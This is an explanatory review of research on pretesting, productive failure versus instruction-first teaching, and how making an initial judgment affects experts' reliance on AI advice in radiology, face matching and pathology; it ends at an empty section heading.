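Roediger and Marsh (2005) gave undergraduates a multiple-choice test on passages, only some of which the students had read, and didn't tell them which of their answers were right. The students then answered questions on the same facts without any options to choose from, and the researchers warned them not to guess.

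Taking the multiple-choice test helped overall, as students gave more right answers to questions they had already seen than to new ones. But they also gave more wrong answers that had appeared as options on the first test, especially when that test had offered more options. Since students were supposed to leave a question blank if they weren't sure, many of them had probably come to believe these answers. Fazio, Marsh and colleagues later found that both the benefit and the harm were smaller after a week, but still present.

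Whether a test without feedback helps or harms students depends on how many answers they get right. On a 50-question test, a student who gets 40 right mostly practices remembering true things, while a student who gets 15 right mostly practices remembering false ones. Marsh, Agarwal and Roediger found a pattern like this with old questions from the SAT II, a set of subject tests for American college applicants. As Richland and colleagues describe the results, taking the test without feedback improved later recall for people who had done fairly well on it, made no difference to weaker undergraduates, and harmed high school students.

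Feedback largely corrects wrong first answers. Butler and Roediger (2008) had people study passages and take a multiple-choice test. Some saw the right answers immediately, some after a delay and some not at all. On a later test without options, both groups that saw the answers gave more right answers and repeated fewer of the wrong options than the group that didn't.

Errors also seem to recur rarely in pretesting experiments, where people almost always guess wrong at first and then see the right answer. In *Testing before learning*, Mera and colleagues (2025) compared people who guessed before studying with people who only copied out the material and so made no errors. The guessers remembered more, and their wrong guesses rarely turned up on the final test. People who took a test after studying did about as well as the guessers.

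People can correct a wrong first answer without being told it was wrong. Richland and colleagues never told their students which guesses were wrong, and left them to find the answers in the text they read next. This worked because the text was accurate and covered the questions. The researchers warn that a test with no instruction afterwards probably does little to help with the questions a student got wrong.

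Pan and Rivers (2023), in *Metacognitive awareness of the pretesting effect improves with self-regulation support*, include studying the correct answers afterwards in their definition of the pretesting effect, and the experiments on uncorrected errors justify this. A wrong first answer helps when a reliable correction follows and can do harm when none does. AI advice comes when a correction would, but the advice itself may be wrong.

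## Solving problems before being taught how

A pretest question usually asks for a word or a fact, and guessing takes a few seconds. Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich who developed productive failure, has students work on one problem for up to two class periods before teaching starts.

*Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes two phases. In the generation phase, students produce as many solutions as they can from what they already know. The teacher encourages them to persist but gives no help with the content. In the consolidation phase, the teacher compares the students' solutions with one another and then with the correct method, so students can see what theirs left out. Productive failure is one kind of "problem solving first," which covers any lesson where students attempt a problem before being taught how to solve it. Most studies compare it with "instruction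 first," in which the teacher explains the method and students then practice it.

The problem must also be designed so that students can make some progress, try more than one approach, and tell for themselves when an approach gives an answer that makes no sense. If they can't get started, the teacher has no attempts to build on.

### The striker problem

In a problem Kapur has used in several studies, the managers of a soccer club have to choose among three strikers who all want the same salary. The managers want the most consistent player and a formula for consistency that is fair to all three. Students get a table of the goals each striker scored in each of 20 years. The students, who are 14 or 15 and go to school in Singapore, can calculate an average and draw a graph, but they won't study standard deviation until the following year.

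The table below shows the results of applying their typical inventions to the goals that Kapur and Roll list. The last two rows come from the lesson that follows.

| Measure | Arwen | Backhand | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average goals per year | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Range (best year minus worst) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Years with exactly 14 goals | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Sum of year-to-year changes, keeping signs | 0 | 2 | 5 |
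| Sum of year-to-year changes, ignoring signs | 84 | 54 | 91 |
| Average distance from 14 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Standard deviation | 2.63 | 2.39 | 3.45 |

The players have the same average. They also have the same range, because each had a best year of 19 goals and a worst year of 9. Kapur and Roll made both equal so that students would have to look at how the other scores are spread out. Even with different data, the range would be a crude measure because it ignores 18 of the 20 years.

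Some students count how often each player hit his average exactly. This correctly ranks Backhand first, but it treats a year with 15 goals and a year with 19 as equally inconsistent.

Adding up the changes from one year to the next seems more promising, since a consistent player's tally shouldn't vary much, but it fails if students keep the plus and minus signs. The rises then cancel the falls, leaving only the difference between the first and last years. Arwen scored 14 goals in both 1988 and 2007, so his total is 0, which would make him perfectly consistent even though his tally rose or fell by four or five goals every year.

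Groups that notice the cancelling may drop the signs. Arwen's total is then 84, nearly as high as Right's 91. But this total depends on the order of the years. If Arwen had scored the same 20 tallies in ascending order, his total would be 10. His total is high because he alternated better and worse years, even though few were far from his average. A sum also grows with the length of a career, so a player with 20 seasons will tend to look less consistent than one with 10.

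*Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure* (Kapur and Bielaczyc, 2011) reports that groups of three students came up with about seven solutions on average, but no group found the standard deviation.

### From the inventions to the formula

Kapur and Bielaczyc list ten points students need to grasp about standard deviation, most of which explain a step in the formula. Students' invented methods are useful here because they go wrong at particular steps. A lesson using Backhand's goals might go like this.

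Yearly changes depend on the order of the years, so the teacher measures every year from one fixed point instead, the average of 14. Backhand's 13 goals in 1988 become −1, his 9 goals in 1989 become −5, and his 16 goals in 1990 become +2. Simply adding these deviations doesn't work, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. Arwen looked perfect because of the same kind of cancelling. Squaring removes the signs and gives 1, 25 and 4 for those three years, and 114 for all 20. The teacher divides by the number of years, so that a long career doesn't count against a player, and gets 5.7. Since this is in squared goals, she takes the square root and gets 2.39 goals:

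standard deviation = √(sum of squared deviations from the average ÷ number of values)

Arwen's standard deviation is 2.63 and Right's is 3.45. Backhand is the most consistent, and Arwen is much closer to him than to Right, which the yearly changes had hidden.

A student might ask why the teacher doesn't just ignore the signs and average the distances. That works too, and it ranks the players in the same order, but squaring gives extreme years more weight. One year that is 5 goals from the mean adds as much as 25 years that are 1 goal from it, so a single unusual season can raise a player's standard deviation a lot.

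A student who has only seen the formula could also calculate 2.39, but Kapur claims she would be less able to explain why the formula has each of its parts or to adapt it to a new problem.

### Kapur's experiments

Kapur and Bielaczyc ran three experiments at boys' schools in Singapore, each with two classes taught by the same teacher. In the first experiment, the problem-first class spent two periods on the striker problem and two on the teacher's explanation. The instruction-first class spent all four periods on explanation and practice. It also did marked homework, while the problem-first class got none. In the second experiment, the comparison class spent the first two periods judging and ranking seven solutions that earlier students had invented and the researchers had rewritten for clarity. Both classes then had the same lesson.

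The table gives the average scores out of 10. The items on flawed measures asked students to evaluate inadequate ways of measuring spread.

| Type of test item | Problem first (experiment 1) | Instruction first (experiment 1) | Problem first (experiment 2) | Judging others' solutions first (experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating a standard deviation | 8.70 | 8.69 | 9.60 | 9.43 |
| Comparing sets of data | 7.39 | 5.97 | 9.83 | 9.34 |
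| Evaluating flawed measures | 6.12 | 3.01 | 4.77 | 3.44 |
| Adding data without changing the average or spread | not tested | not tested | 7.50 | 5.08 |

In the first experiment, both classes calculated a standard deviation equally well, although the instruction-first class had practiced it more. On the flawed measures, the problem-first class scored about 1.4 standard deviations higher, a very large gap for an educational experiment.

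Part of that gap probably comes from the test, which had only two items of this type. One concerned a measure that changes when the data come in a different order, and the other concerned outliers. The problem-first students had invented measures like these and then heard their teacher critique them, so they had practiced for these items in a way that the other class hadn't. Spotting a bad measure is a useful skill, but two items on it are weak evidence of how well the students understood standard deviation in general.

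The other weakness is that Kapur and Bielaczyc compared only two classes, each given a different treatment, so any other difference between the classes could have affected the result. They did check that no student knew the standard deviation beforehand and that the classes' pretest scores didn't differ reliably.

Kapur's 2014 randomized experiment, described in *Learning from productive failure* (Kapur, 2015), dealt with this second problem. Students worked alone and were randomly assigned to solve the problem first, study other students' failed solutions first, or receive instruction first. Those who tried the problem themselves learned the most, followed by those who studied failed solutions, and then those who went straight to instruction. The problem-first students did better on both understanding and transfer.

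In Kapur's 2013 study of 136 eighth graders, students who invented their own solutions reported more mental effort than students who evaluated someone else's. They were also more interested in learning the correct solution, though the two groups said they were equally engaged. The inventors then did better on understanding and transfer.

These studies mostly measure what students can do soon after the lesson. In a 2012 study of 133 ninth graders, the test came the next day. A lead of 1.4 standard deviations on an end-of-unit test doesn't show that students would still be ahead the following year. The blog of Learning and the Brain, a conference organizer, reviewed a comparison in a Canadian biology course. It reports that in the longer term productive failure helped low-performing students more than other active teaching did, but made no difference for everyone else.

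### Why a failed attempt might help

*Towards a Theory of When and How Problem Solving Followed by Instruction* (2017) sets out mechanisms by which attempting a problem could help students learn from later instruction. The attempt may bring to mind relevant knowledge they already have, make them aware of what they don't know, and direct their attention to the features of the problem that matter instead of surface details such as soccer and salaries.

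Kapur's evidence that prior knowledge matters comes from counting the solutions students invented. In the 2012 study, students who invented more solutions scored higher on all three types of test item, including calculation. A later study makes it less likely that better students were simply doing more of everything. Kapur and Bielaczyc tested 302 students from three schools with very different national examination results, and the schools differed much less in how many solutions their students invented. Students at all three learned more from productive failure than from instruction first. The number of solutions could still reflect motivation or persistence, which would also help on the test, so the correlation is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed how many solutions students produced.

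Noticing a gap in their knowledge could help students by making them more receptive to the new concept and more interested in the solution, according to an ETH Zurich press release, *Those who fail productively are all the wiser*. The eighth graders who wanted to know the correct solution fit this account. Curiosity was also one explanation for why wrong guesses help people remember facts.

The third experiment by Kapur and Bielaczyc tested whether telling students the important features works as well as having them try the problem first. In the comparison class, the teacher explained all ten features while introducing the formula and kept returning to them during practice. This seems to have removed most of the advantage of going first. The problem-first class was still reliably better at evaluating flawed measures, but not at anything else. A good explanation can apparently do much of what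 a failed attempt does, though Kapur found an effect on transfer again in 2014.

Designers can also draw attention to a feature with contrasting cases, which are sets of data that differ in one respect. Loibl, Tillema and colleagues (2020) found in *The effect of contrasting cases during problem solving* that such cases affected neither the quality of students' attempts nor their test scores. In the same study, delaying instruction didn't improve understanding, and students taught first did better on procedures. The proposed mechanisms may be right, but designing materials to trigger them doesn't reliably produce more learning.

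Students may not have to fail personally, either. *Productive versus vicarious failure* describes an experiment in which some students tried to solve a problem and others saw another student's attempts, and the two groups learned equally well from the lesson that followed. But Kapur found in three studies that inventing solutions worked better than evaluating other people's. If watching does work as well, productive failure differs from the generation effect, which depends on a person producing the answer herself. A trainee radiologist might then learn as much from another trainee's misreadings as from her own, if someone explained them afterwards.

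### What 166 comparisons found

In 2021, Tanmay Sinha and Kapur combined 53 studies, with 166 comparisons between problem solving first and instruction first and more than 12,000 participants. Students who solved problems first scored higher on tests of understanding and transfer, by an average of g = 0.36 (95 percent interval 0.20 to 0.51). With a difference of that size, the average problem-first student would do better than about 64 percent of instruction-first students.

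For procedures, such as calculating a standard deviation, the order made no detectable difference (effect −0.03, interval −0.20 to 0.15). Kapur and Roll conclude that teachers should save productive failure for three to five big ideas a semester.

The effect was also slightly negative for children in grades 2 to 5 (−0.09). Most of them produced several solutions, but Sinha and Kapur suspect that the children's knowledge wasn't relevant enough or that they couldn't yet check their own ideas. Instruction first also worked better for general skills, such as designing an experiment that changes only one thing at a time. A student who compares two ramps that differ in both steepness and surface gets a result that looks fine and can't see that the comparison was unfair, whereas a student whose formula rates an erratic striker as perfectly consistent has a chance of noticing the mistake.

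Productive failure seems to need some way for people to discover that their answer falls short, through their own intuition or from a teacher, but a radiologist who marks a blood vessel as a nodule doesn't find out from the scan.

Sinha and Kapur also scored the studies on seven features of productive failure, including whether students worked in groups, whether they produced several solutions, and whether the teaching built on those solutions. Lessons with more of these features had larger effects, up to 0.58. Effects were reliably larger when the teaching built on the students' own attempts, but this happened in only 45 percent of the comparisons. Most of the evidence on problem solving first therefore comes from a simpler procedure, in which students try the problem and the teacher then gives much the same lesson as they would have otherwise.

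### How far to trust the average

The 0.36 comes from a narrow search by Sinha and Kapur. It ended in June 2019 and covered only papers that cited at least one of five publications by Kapur. It would have missed researchers who study the order of examples and problems for other reasons and don't mention productive failure, and they might well have found different results. The search could still include papers by critics, since they cite Kapur too.

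Kapur also has a stake in the answer, since he developed the method, ran many of the studies and co-wrote the review. FORRT's *Productive failure in mathematical problem solving*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of an early Kapur study, also by Kapur. But Schwartz and Martin had success with a similar method in 2004, before Kapur's first studies, and DeCaro and Rittle-Johnson found in 2012 that children learned more from instruction after exploring math problems. However, the effect was larger in Asia, where Kapur ran his Singapore studies, than in Europe and North America, where about three times as many research groups work on the question. Differences in schooling could explain this, and so could differences between researchers.

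The estimate after correcting for publication bias is harder to believe. Such corrections lowered the averages for the generation effect and for pretesting, but Sinha and Kapur's raised theirs from 0.36 to 0.87. They used a p-curve, which estimates the true effect from the statistically significant results alone. If the true effect varies between classrooms, those results come disproportionately from classrooms where it was large, and 0.87 is an estimate for the successful studies, not for problem solving first in general. The 0.36 is the better figure to use, since their other check found no sign of missing studies, which would mean it needs no correction.

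About half of the comparisons (81 of 166) were randomized experiments, which changed only the order of the two phases. The rest compared whole classes, which often also differed in their teachers, their materials or the help students received. The randomized experiments were better controlled but less faithful to the design of productive failure, with 32 percent of its features on average, compared with 77 percent for the classroom comparisons.

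The randomized experiments may understate what productive failure can do, because they mostly tested versions that left out some of its features. Sinha and Kapur estimate that a gap of 45 percentage points in the features included goes with a difference of about 0.29 in effect size. Alternatively, the classroom studies may overstate what it can do, because the extra benefit came from a more enthusiastic teacher or a better lesson. The two kinds of study didn't differ reliably in their average effects, which doesn't favor either explanation. Settling the question would take large randomized experiments with the full design, including a teacher who builds on what students invented.

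Claims for the method outside the journals deserve more skepticism. Kapur and Roll say an effect of 0.58 is about three times the effect a good teacher has in a year. But it is much easier to produce a gain on a test of one concept soon after the lesson than across a whole subject over a year, so the two figures aren't really comparable.

The ETH press release also describes the university's linear algebra course, where students could try problems before five key lectures each semester. About 60 percent did. Normally about 55 percent of students pass the course, and according to the release, the volunteers' success rate was 20 percent higher, which would be 66 percent. But volunteers are probably more diligent than other students. If the other 40 percent passed at a rate of 38.5 percent, the overall pass rate would still be 55 percent, and the problems would have achieved nothing. The release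 doesn't give the other students' pass rate, so this remains possible.

### The case for teaching first

The main opposition comes from cognitive load theory, which John Sweller developed. People can hold only a few new items in mind at once, but they can treat something they already know well as a single item. Someone who understands standard deviation can think of "spread around the average" as one idea. A student who doesn't has to keep track of the average, the individual scores, the signs and the goal of the problem, and searching for a solution uses up capacity she could have used for learning. On this theory, a teacher should first show her how to solve the problem, preferably with worked examples, and reduce the help as she improves.

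Kirschner, Sweller and Clark argued in 2006 that almost all the experiments favor explicit instruction when material is new to the learner. Sweller asked in 2010, in a passage Kapur quotes, what is gained by leaving a learner to search for a solution when the search takes a long time and may end in a poor solution or none.

Kapur replies that much of this evidence compares teaching with no teaching. In a study by Klahr and Nigam, for example, children who were taught how to design a fair experiment did better than children left to discover it. Kapur agrees that discovery alone doesn't work, and his own students never found the standard deviation. But the comparison doesn't show that a failed attempt is useless when teaching follows it. To test that, researchers have to teach both groups and change only the order.

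Kapur also disputes the assumption that the material is entirely new to students. A 14-year-old who has never heard of standard deviation still has a sense of what a consistent striker looks like. A problem that draws on that knowledge, which is already in long-term memory, should put less strain on working memory than the theory predicts. Kapur argues that researchers who define knowledge as knowing the correct formula will miss this informal understanding.

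Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller made the fairer comparison in 2020, with two randomized experiments that varied only the order of instruction and problem solving. In the first, with 64 students, instruction first was better for problems like those in the lesson, and the order made no difference to transfer. The second, with 71 students, used material with higher element interactivity, meaning that learners had to consider more interdependent things at once. Instruction first was better for both similar problems and transfer problems.

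Kapur's point about discovery doesn't apply to these results, because both groups got the teaching. Sinha and Kapur acknowledge that the advantage of problem solving first may shrink as the material becomes more complex, though they call element interactivity an ill-defined way of measuring complexity. They have a point, because the number of items a student has to keep in mind at once depends on what she already knows, so researchers can't just count them from the lesson plan. When an experiment favors problem solving first, a defender of the theory can always say that the material was simple enough. The theory would be easier to test if researchers measured complexity before running the experiment.

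Still, the two sides disagree less than it may seem. Chen and Kalyuga (2020), in *Exploring factors influencing the effectiveness of explicit instruction first and problem-solving first*, suggest that whether instruction or problem-solving should come first may depend on factors such as complexity. Zhang and Sweller (2024), in *Instructional sequences in science teaching*, make a similar proposal for investigations in science classes, and note that complexity depends partly on students' expertise. The same scan can be a set of interacting details to a first-year trainee and a familiar pattern to an experienced radiologist. If the theory is right, attempting the scan alone takes much more mental effort for the trainee, who also has more to learn.

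### Help during the attempt

The theory also implies that some guidance during the attempt should help, by reducing the load while leaving students something to work out. Kapur tested this in 2011 with 109 seventh graders in three classes. One class tried the problem without help, another got hints and clarifications as they worked, and a third was taught first. The unaided class did best on every type of item. The class with hints did only marginally better than the class taught first, and the difference wasn't reliable.

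In a 2013 study, Loibl and Rummel compared guided and unguided attempts. The guidance came as prompts that pointed out, for instance, a case in which a student's solution wouldn't work. Guided students produced better solutions but didn't score higher on the later test, so judging the guidance by their first attempts would have overstated how much it helped them learn. Kapur suggests that poor solutions can be as useful as good ones, because both give the teacher something to compare with the correct method.

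*From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021), a meta-analysis from Kapur's research group at ETH, covers 118 comparisons from 33 articles. Some compared unaided attempts with attempts that had scaffolding, meaning hints, prompts or other support. The difference was −0.08, slightly in favor of support, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.04. In a separate analysis, the probability that the true difference is smaller than 0.2 was 99 percent. Support during the attempt seems to make little difference, which fits poorly with both cognitive load theory and Kapur's 2011 result.

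Correcting for publication bias turned this near-zero difference into a moderate effect of 0.55 in the opposite direction, in favor of unaided attempts. This is one more reason to doubt the correction and set aside the 0.87.

In the same meta-analysis, problem solving came out ahead of other ways of preparing for a lesson by 0.22, but the interval, from −0.06 to 0.51, includes zero. This agrees with the experiment in which watching another student fail worked as well as failing. Students may only need to spend time on the problem and think about possible solutions before the teacher explains the right one.

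### Newer comparisons

Recent work hasn't settled whether problem solving or instruction should come first. *Teaching Discipline-Based Problem Solving*, a guide for biology instructors, concludes that strong evidence supports both orders. *Sequencing Problem-Solving and Worked Examples*, an April 2026 conference poster, reported an experiment in which 124 participants learned to solve mathematical equations by solving problems, studying worked examples, or doing both in one order or the other. All the groups that solved problems, including the one that never saw an example, did better than the group that only studied examples.

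Solving equations is mostly a procedure, and Sinha and Kapur found that for learning procedures, it doesn't matter whether problem solving comes before or after instruction. For such skills, whether learners solve any problems themselves may matter more than when they do so.

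## What an initial judgment does to reliance on AI advice

A student who has struggled with a problem can usually accept the teacher's explanation, but a radiologist who has read a scan has to decide how far to follow each of the AI's flags, because some of them are wrong. Reading the scan before seeing the flags could make her more or less likely to follow them.

If a radiologist sees the AI's flags before judging the scan herself, they become an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates toward it. A mark on a lung is relevant, which probably makes it harder to set aside. It shows her where to look and what to look for, so she may see a nodule there without asking whether it could be a vessel.

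If the radiologist records her own reading first, the software's flags can't shape it, but she then anchors on her own answer. People usually discount other people's advice. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested that this is because people know the reasons for their own opinions but not the reasons for an adviser's. The radiologist knows which shadow led her to report a nodule, while the software may show her only a mark and a percentage.

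Committing to a choice may also change how people weigh later evidence. Talluri, Urai and colleagues tested this in *Confirmation Bias through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence* (2018). People judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw a second cloud, and then estimated the average direction of both. The second cloud influenced them more when it agreed with their first choice.

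Neither anchoring nor loyalty to one's own answer depends on whether the advice is right. If these were the only effects, judging first would make the radiologist reject good and bad flags alike. But examining the scan first also gives her evidence to check the flags against, so she might reject the bad ones and still accept the good ones, as designers hope.

### Veterinary radiologists who answered first

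Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) ran the comparison in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists employed by Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked each of 33 possible findings as present or absent. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged it with a red triangle when the score reached 60 percent. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their diagnoses before revealing the AI's output, and could then revise them.

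The researchers treated the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the correct answer for each image. They picked many images on which those radiologists had disagreed, because an anchor should matter most when people are unsure.

| Measure | Concurrent advice | Judge-first |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Unflagged findings marked as present | 7% | 8% |
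| Correct diagnoses | 91% | 90% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Images on which the radiologist called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The two-point gap in overall agreement is hard to interpret because most findings are absent from most dogs. The AI flagged only 11 percent of possible findings, so a radiologist who never marked anything as present would have agreed with it on 89 percent. She would also have been correct about 93 percent of the time, more often than either group. The six-point gap on flagged findings is more informative but still uncertain. If the order made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time.

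The best evidence of anchoring comes from findings close to the 60 percent cutoff. A finding that scores 58 is nearly the same as one that scores 61, but only the second gets a red triangle. In the concurrent group, radiologists marked 20 percent of the findings just below the cutoff as present and 48 percent of those just above it. In the judge-first group, the figures were 25 and 40 percent. The judge-first radiologists hadn't seen the triangles when they answered, so most of their 15-point jump presumably reflects real differences between the findings. The concurrent group's jump was 13 points larger, which is a rough estimate of the triangle's effect.

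The two groups differed mainly on minor findings. When the AI flagged a finding that wasn't critical to the animal's health, the concurrent group accepted it 76 percent of the time and the judge-first group 65 percent. For critical findings, the figures were 67 and 65 percent. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing their other results, so it is tentative. They suggest that radiologists put more effort into the critical diagnoses and paid less attention to the AI's flags when making them.

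### Why so few radiologists changed their minds

After seeing the AI's output, the radiologists who judged first changed 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses. In 47 cases they added a finding the AI had flagged, and in 18 they removed one it had not flagged. They revised only about 5 percent of the diagnoses on which they disagreed with the AI.

This affects how to read every other result in the experiment. The judge-first group's final diagnoses were almost exactly the ones they had made alone, so Fogliato and colleagues were in effect comparing radiologists who used an AI with radiologists who barely did. The AI alone was right 94 percent of the time, and the concurrent group gained about a point in accuracy from it, a difference too small for the experiment to confirm. (The judge-first radiologists may still have learned something from the AI's earlier output, which could have shaped their first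 answers on later images.)

Fogliato and colleagues attribute the lack of revision partly to the effort of reopening a finished task. A radiologist who has worked through 33 findings has to compare each one with the AI's output and rebuild the reasoning behind any she doubts. They liken this to recovering from an interruption. People also dislike reversing their decisions for other reasons, such as not wanting to waste effort they have already put in.

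The concurrent group seems to have taken disagreement with the AI more seriously. For each finding, the radiologists said whether they would want a colleague's opinion. When they found something the AI hadn't flagged, radiologists with concurrent advice wanted a second opinion 11 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for those who had judged first. For critical findings, the figures were 22 and 9 percent. The numbers are noisy because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. But the difference suggests a drawback of judging first that accuracy figures would miss. Disagreement with the AI is a useful warning, and people who have already committed to a judgment may be less likely to act on it.

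Concurrent advice also made the radiologists agree more with one another. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the concurrent group scored 0.55 and the judge-first group 0.49. Consistency is usually welcome in a hospital, but if two radiologists read the same scan so that one can catch the other's mistakes, they are less useful as a check when the same flag has influenced both.

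Fogliato and colleagues expected judging first to take longer, but they found no difference. Participants' average times ranged from about one minute per image to over six, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The judge-first group also found the AI useful on half as many images, and the gap grew from under 10 points on the first five images to about 30 on the last five. The experiment can't show how large these effects would be in practice, because it had only 19 participants, they saw one X-ray per dog and no medical history, and no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

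### Advice that appears only when the AI disagrees

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, designed a procedure that points out disagreements, which the veterinary radiologists had to find themselves. In three experiments, participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards. The AI was right on 92.5 percent of the pairs. Participants knew that it could make mistakes but not how often.

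In the third experiment, 86 people each did 40 pairs without the AI, 40 with concurrent advice, and 40 with a judge-first procedure. In the judge-first block, they answered alone and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, in which case they had to answer again. They were more accurate with either form of advice than without it, and accuracy did not differ reliably between the two forms. They got 93.2 percent right in the judge-first block, slightly more than the AI.

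They switched to the AI's answer in 44 percent of the disagreements, compared with about 5 percent for the veterinary radiologists. They switched in 59 percent of the disagreements where the AI was right and 16 percent of those where it was wrong. For every 1,000 pairs, switching corrected about 58 mistakes and spoiled about 9 right answers.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that people follow advice less when it contradicts a decision they have already made, whether the advice is right or wrong, which lowers the risk of overreliance but raises the risk of underreliance. The difference was statistically significant only for right advice. However, only three of the 40 predictions in each block were wrong, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference for wrong advice.

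The comparison behind this conclusion is also uneven. Judge-first participants saw advice only on pairs where they disagreed with the AI, so they saw correct advice only on pairs they had just got wrong. Participants with concurrent advice saw it on every pair, including the easy ones. It's not surprising that the concurrent group agreed with correct advice about 94 percent of the time and the judge-first group only 59 percent.

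A fairer test is to count where people ended up on all the pairs, whether or not they saw advice. Kokje and colleagues' percentages give these totals:

| Mistakes per 1,000 pairs | Concurrent advice | Judge-first, advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, final answer wrong | 56 | 40 |
| AI wrong, final answer wrong | 21 | 28 |
| All mistakes | 77 | 68 |

Counted this way, the judge-first participants conformed to the AI more. Their final answers matched it on about 91 percent of pairs, against 89 percent with concurrent advice, the reverse of what happened with the veterinary radiologists. They made fewer mistakes when the AI was right and more when it was wrong, and Kokje and colleagues report both differences as statistically reliable.

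They attribute the extra mistakes to participants who made the same error as the AI and so never received a warning. This accounts for 19 of the 28 mistakes. But participants with concurrent advice saw the same kinds of faces and would presumably have made many of the same errors, which a wrong prediction on the screen wouldn't have corrected. The unexplained part may be chance, since it rests on about 260 wrong predictions in each condition.

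Judging first can't protect people from errors they share with the AI, and more data wouldn't fix this weakness. The procedure tells people when the AI disagrees with them, so silence means that it agrees. If a radiologist mistakes a vessel for a nodule and her software makes the same mistake, she would see no warning and might feel surer of herself.

People's confidence ratings suggest they didn't find disagreement easy to resolve. They felt surest when they rejected wrong advice. When they switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, they were no more confident than when they made a mistake. Kokje and colleagues didn't collect confidence ratings in the concurrent block, so it's unclear whether committing to an answer first caused this pattern.

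### Looking first without answering

A judge-first procedure makes people examine the case and commit to an answer before the advice arrives. Requiring only the examination seems to have different effects from requiring both.

In the first face-matching experiment, 80 people saw each pair without advice and could press a key to get it, which they did on about 27 percent of pairs. They agreed with advice they had asked for more often than people agreed with advice that appeared automatically, mainly when the advice was right. Looking at the faces first had not made them resist advice, but they asked for it when they were unsure, so they had no answer to defend. On pairs where they didn't ask, they made more mistakes than people shown advice automatically if the AI was right and fewer if it was wrong, and overall accuracy was the same.

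In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict and could ask for its rating of how similar the two faces were. They asked on about 13 percent of pairs, and afterwards they agreed with the AI less than usual. Kokje and colleagues think that people ask for a verdict when they can't decide and for a score when they already doubt the verdict. If so, a request for information from the AI can go with more reliance or less, depending on why the user made it, and the average effect of on-demand advice is a poor guide to its effect on any one person.

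In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the order of information differently. They asked 278 people to consider buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants rated each product after reading its description. They rated it again after seeing either an AI-written summary of customer reviews or some reviews, and a third time after seeing the other source. The researchers altered some of the material so that a positive summary could be paired with negative reviews, or the reverse.

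The AI summary had more influence on people who hadn't yet read the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them before or after the summary. They could change an opinion formed from the summary, but not the other way around. Negative summaries influenced people more than positive ones. Participants said the reviews were more helpful than the summaries, and they often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them.

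Everyone in this experiment gave an initial rating, so it doesn't test what a first judgment does. It does suggest that a first judgment based on little information does little to protect people from later influence. People who had rated a dog leash from its product description still moved their ratings toward whatever they read next. The AI moved people less if they had already read buyers' opinions of the leash. By then they had also rated it a second time, so either the reading or the second rating could be responsible. If the reading matters more, a radiologist who glances at a scan and ticks a box to see the AI's flags may rely on them almost as much as if they hadn't ticked it.

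### How much weight pathologists gave the AI

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumor. The experts first made their estimates alone. Two weeks later, they assessed the same images with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

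On average, the second estimate lay about halfway between the first estimate and the AI's prediction, so the prediction had a weight of about 0.5. A statistical model predicting the second estimate from these two numbers gave the experts' first estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44. The AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 when the countdown was running. Experts who had more experience or were more confident in their first estimates relied on the AI a little less.

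These weights probably overstate the AI's influence. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the weight of advice that ignores the direction of the change. If an expert first estimates 40 percent, the AI predicts 60, and she then estimates 35, the usual formula gives −0.25 because she moved away from the advice. Their version divides the distance she moved by the sum of that distance and her remaining distance from the advice, which gives 5 ÷ (5 + 25), or about 0.17. Two estimates of the same image made two weeks apart will often differ by a few points even without advice, and this measure counts every such difference as reliance.

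The statistical model has a subtler version of the same problem. An expert who looks at an image again may come closer to the truth on her own, and if the AI is also close to the truth, the model will attribute some of her improvement to the AI. A third round without the AI would have shown how large this effect is.

Because two weeks separated the rounds, the experts were not defending an answer they had just given when they saw the AI's prediction. If recent commitment made people much more stubborn, the experts should have given the AI more weight than people do right after writing down an estimate. Rosbach and colleagues cite two studies that allow a rough comparison. General practitioners who estimated patients' cancer risk with an AI's help gave it a weight of 0.54, and the average in a 2019 study of algorithmic advice by Logg and colleagues was about 0.45. The experts' weight was similar,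 which gives no sign of a large commitment effect, but the tasks and people differ too much for this to rule one out.

All of these figures are higher than the 0.3 typical for advice from other people, so the discounting that Yaniv and Kleinberger described may be weaker when the adviser is a machine.

The pathologists were only partly able to tell good advice from bad. The AI did well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. The experts gave less weight to poor predictions than to good ones, and their estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI than without it. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum for a sample to qualify for one type of genetic test. In 67 of 560 cases, an expert switched sides to agree with the AI. The switch was from wrong to right in 29 of those cases and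 from right to wrong in 38.

### When the AI sees the first answer

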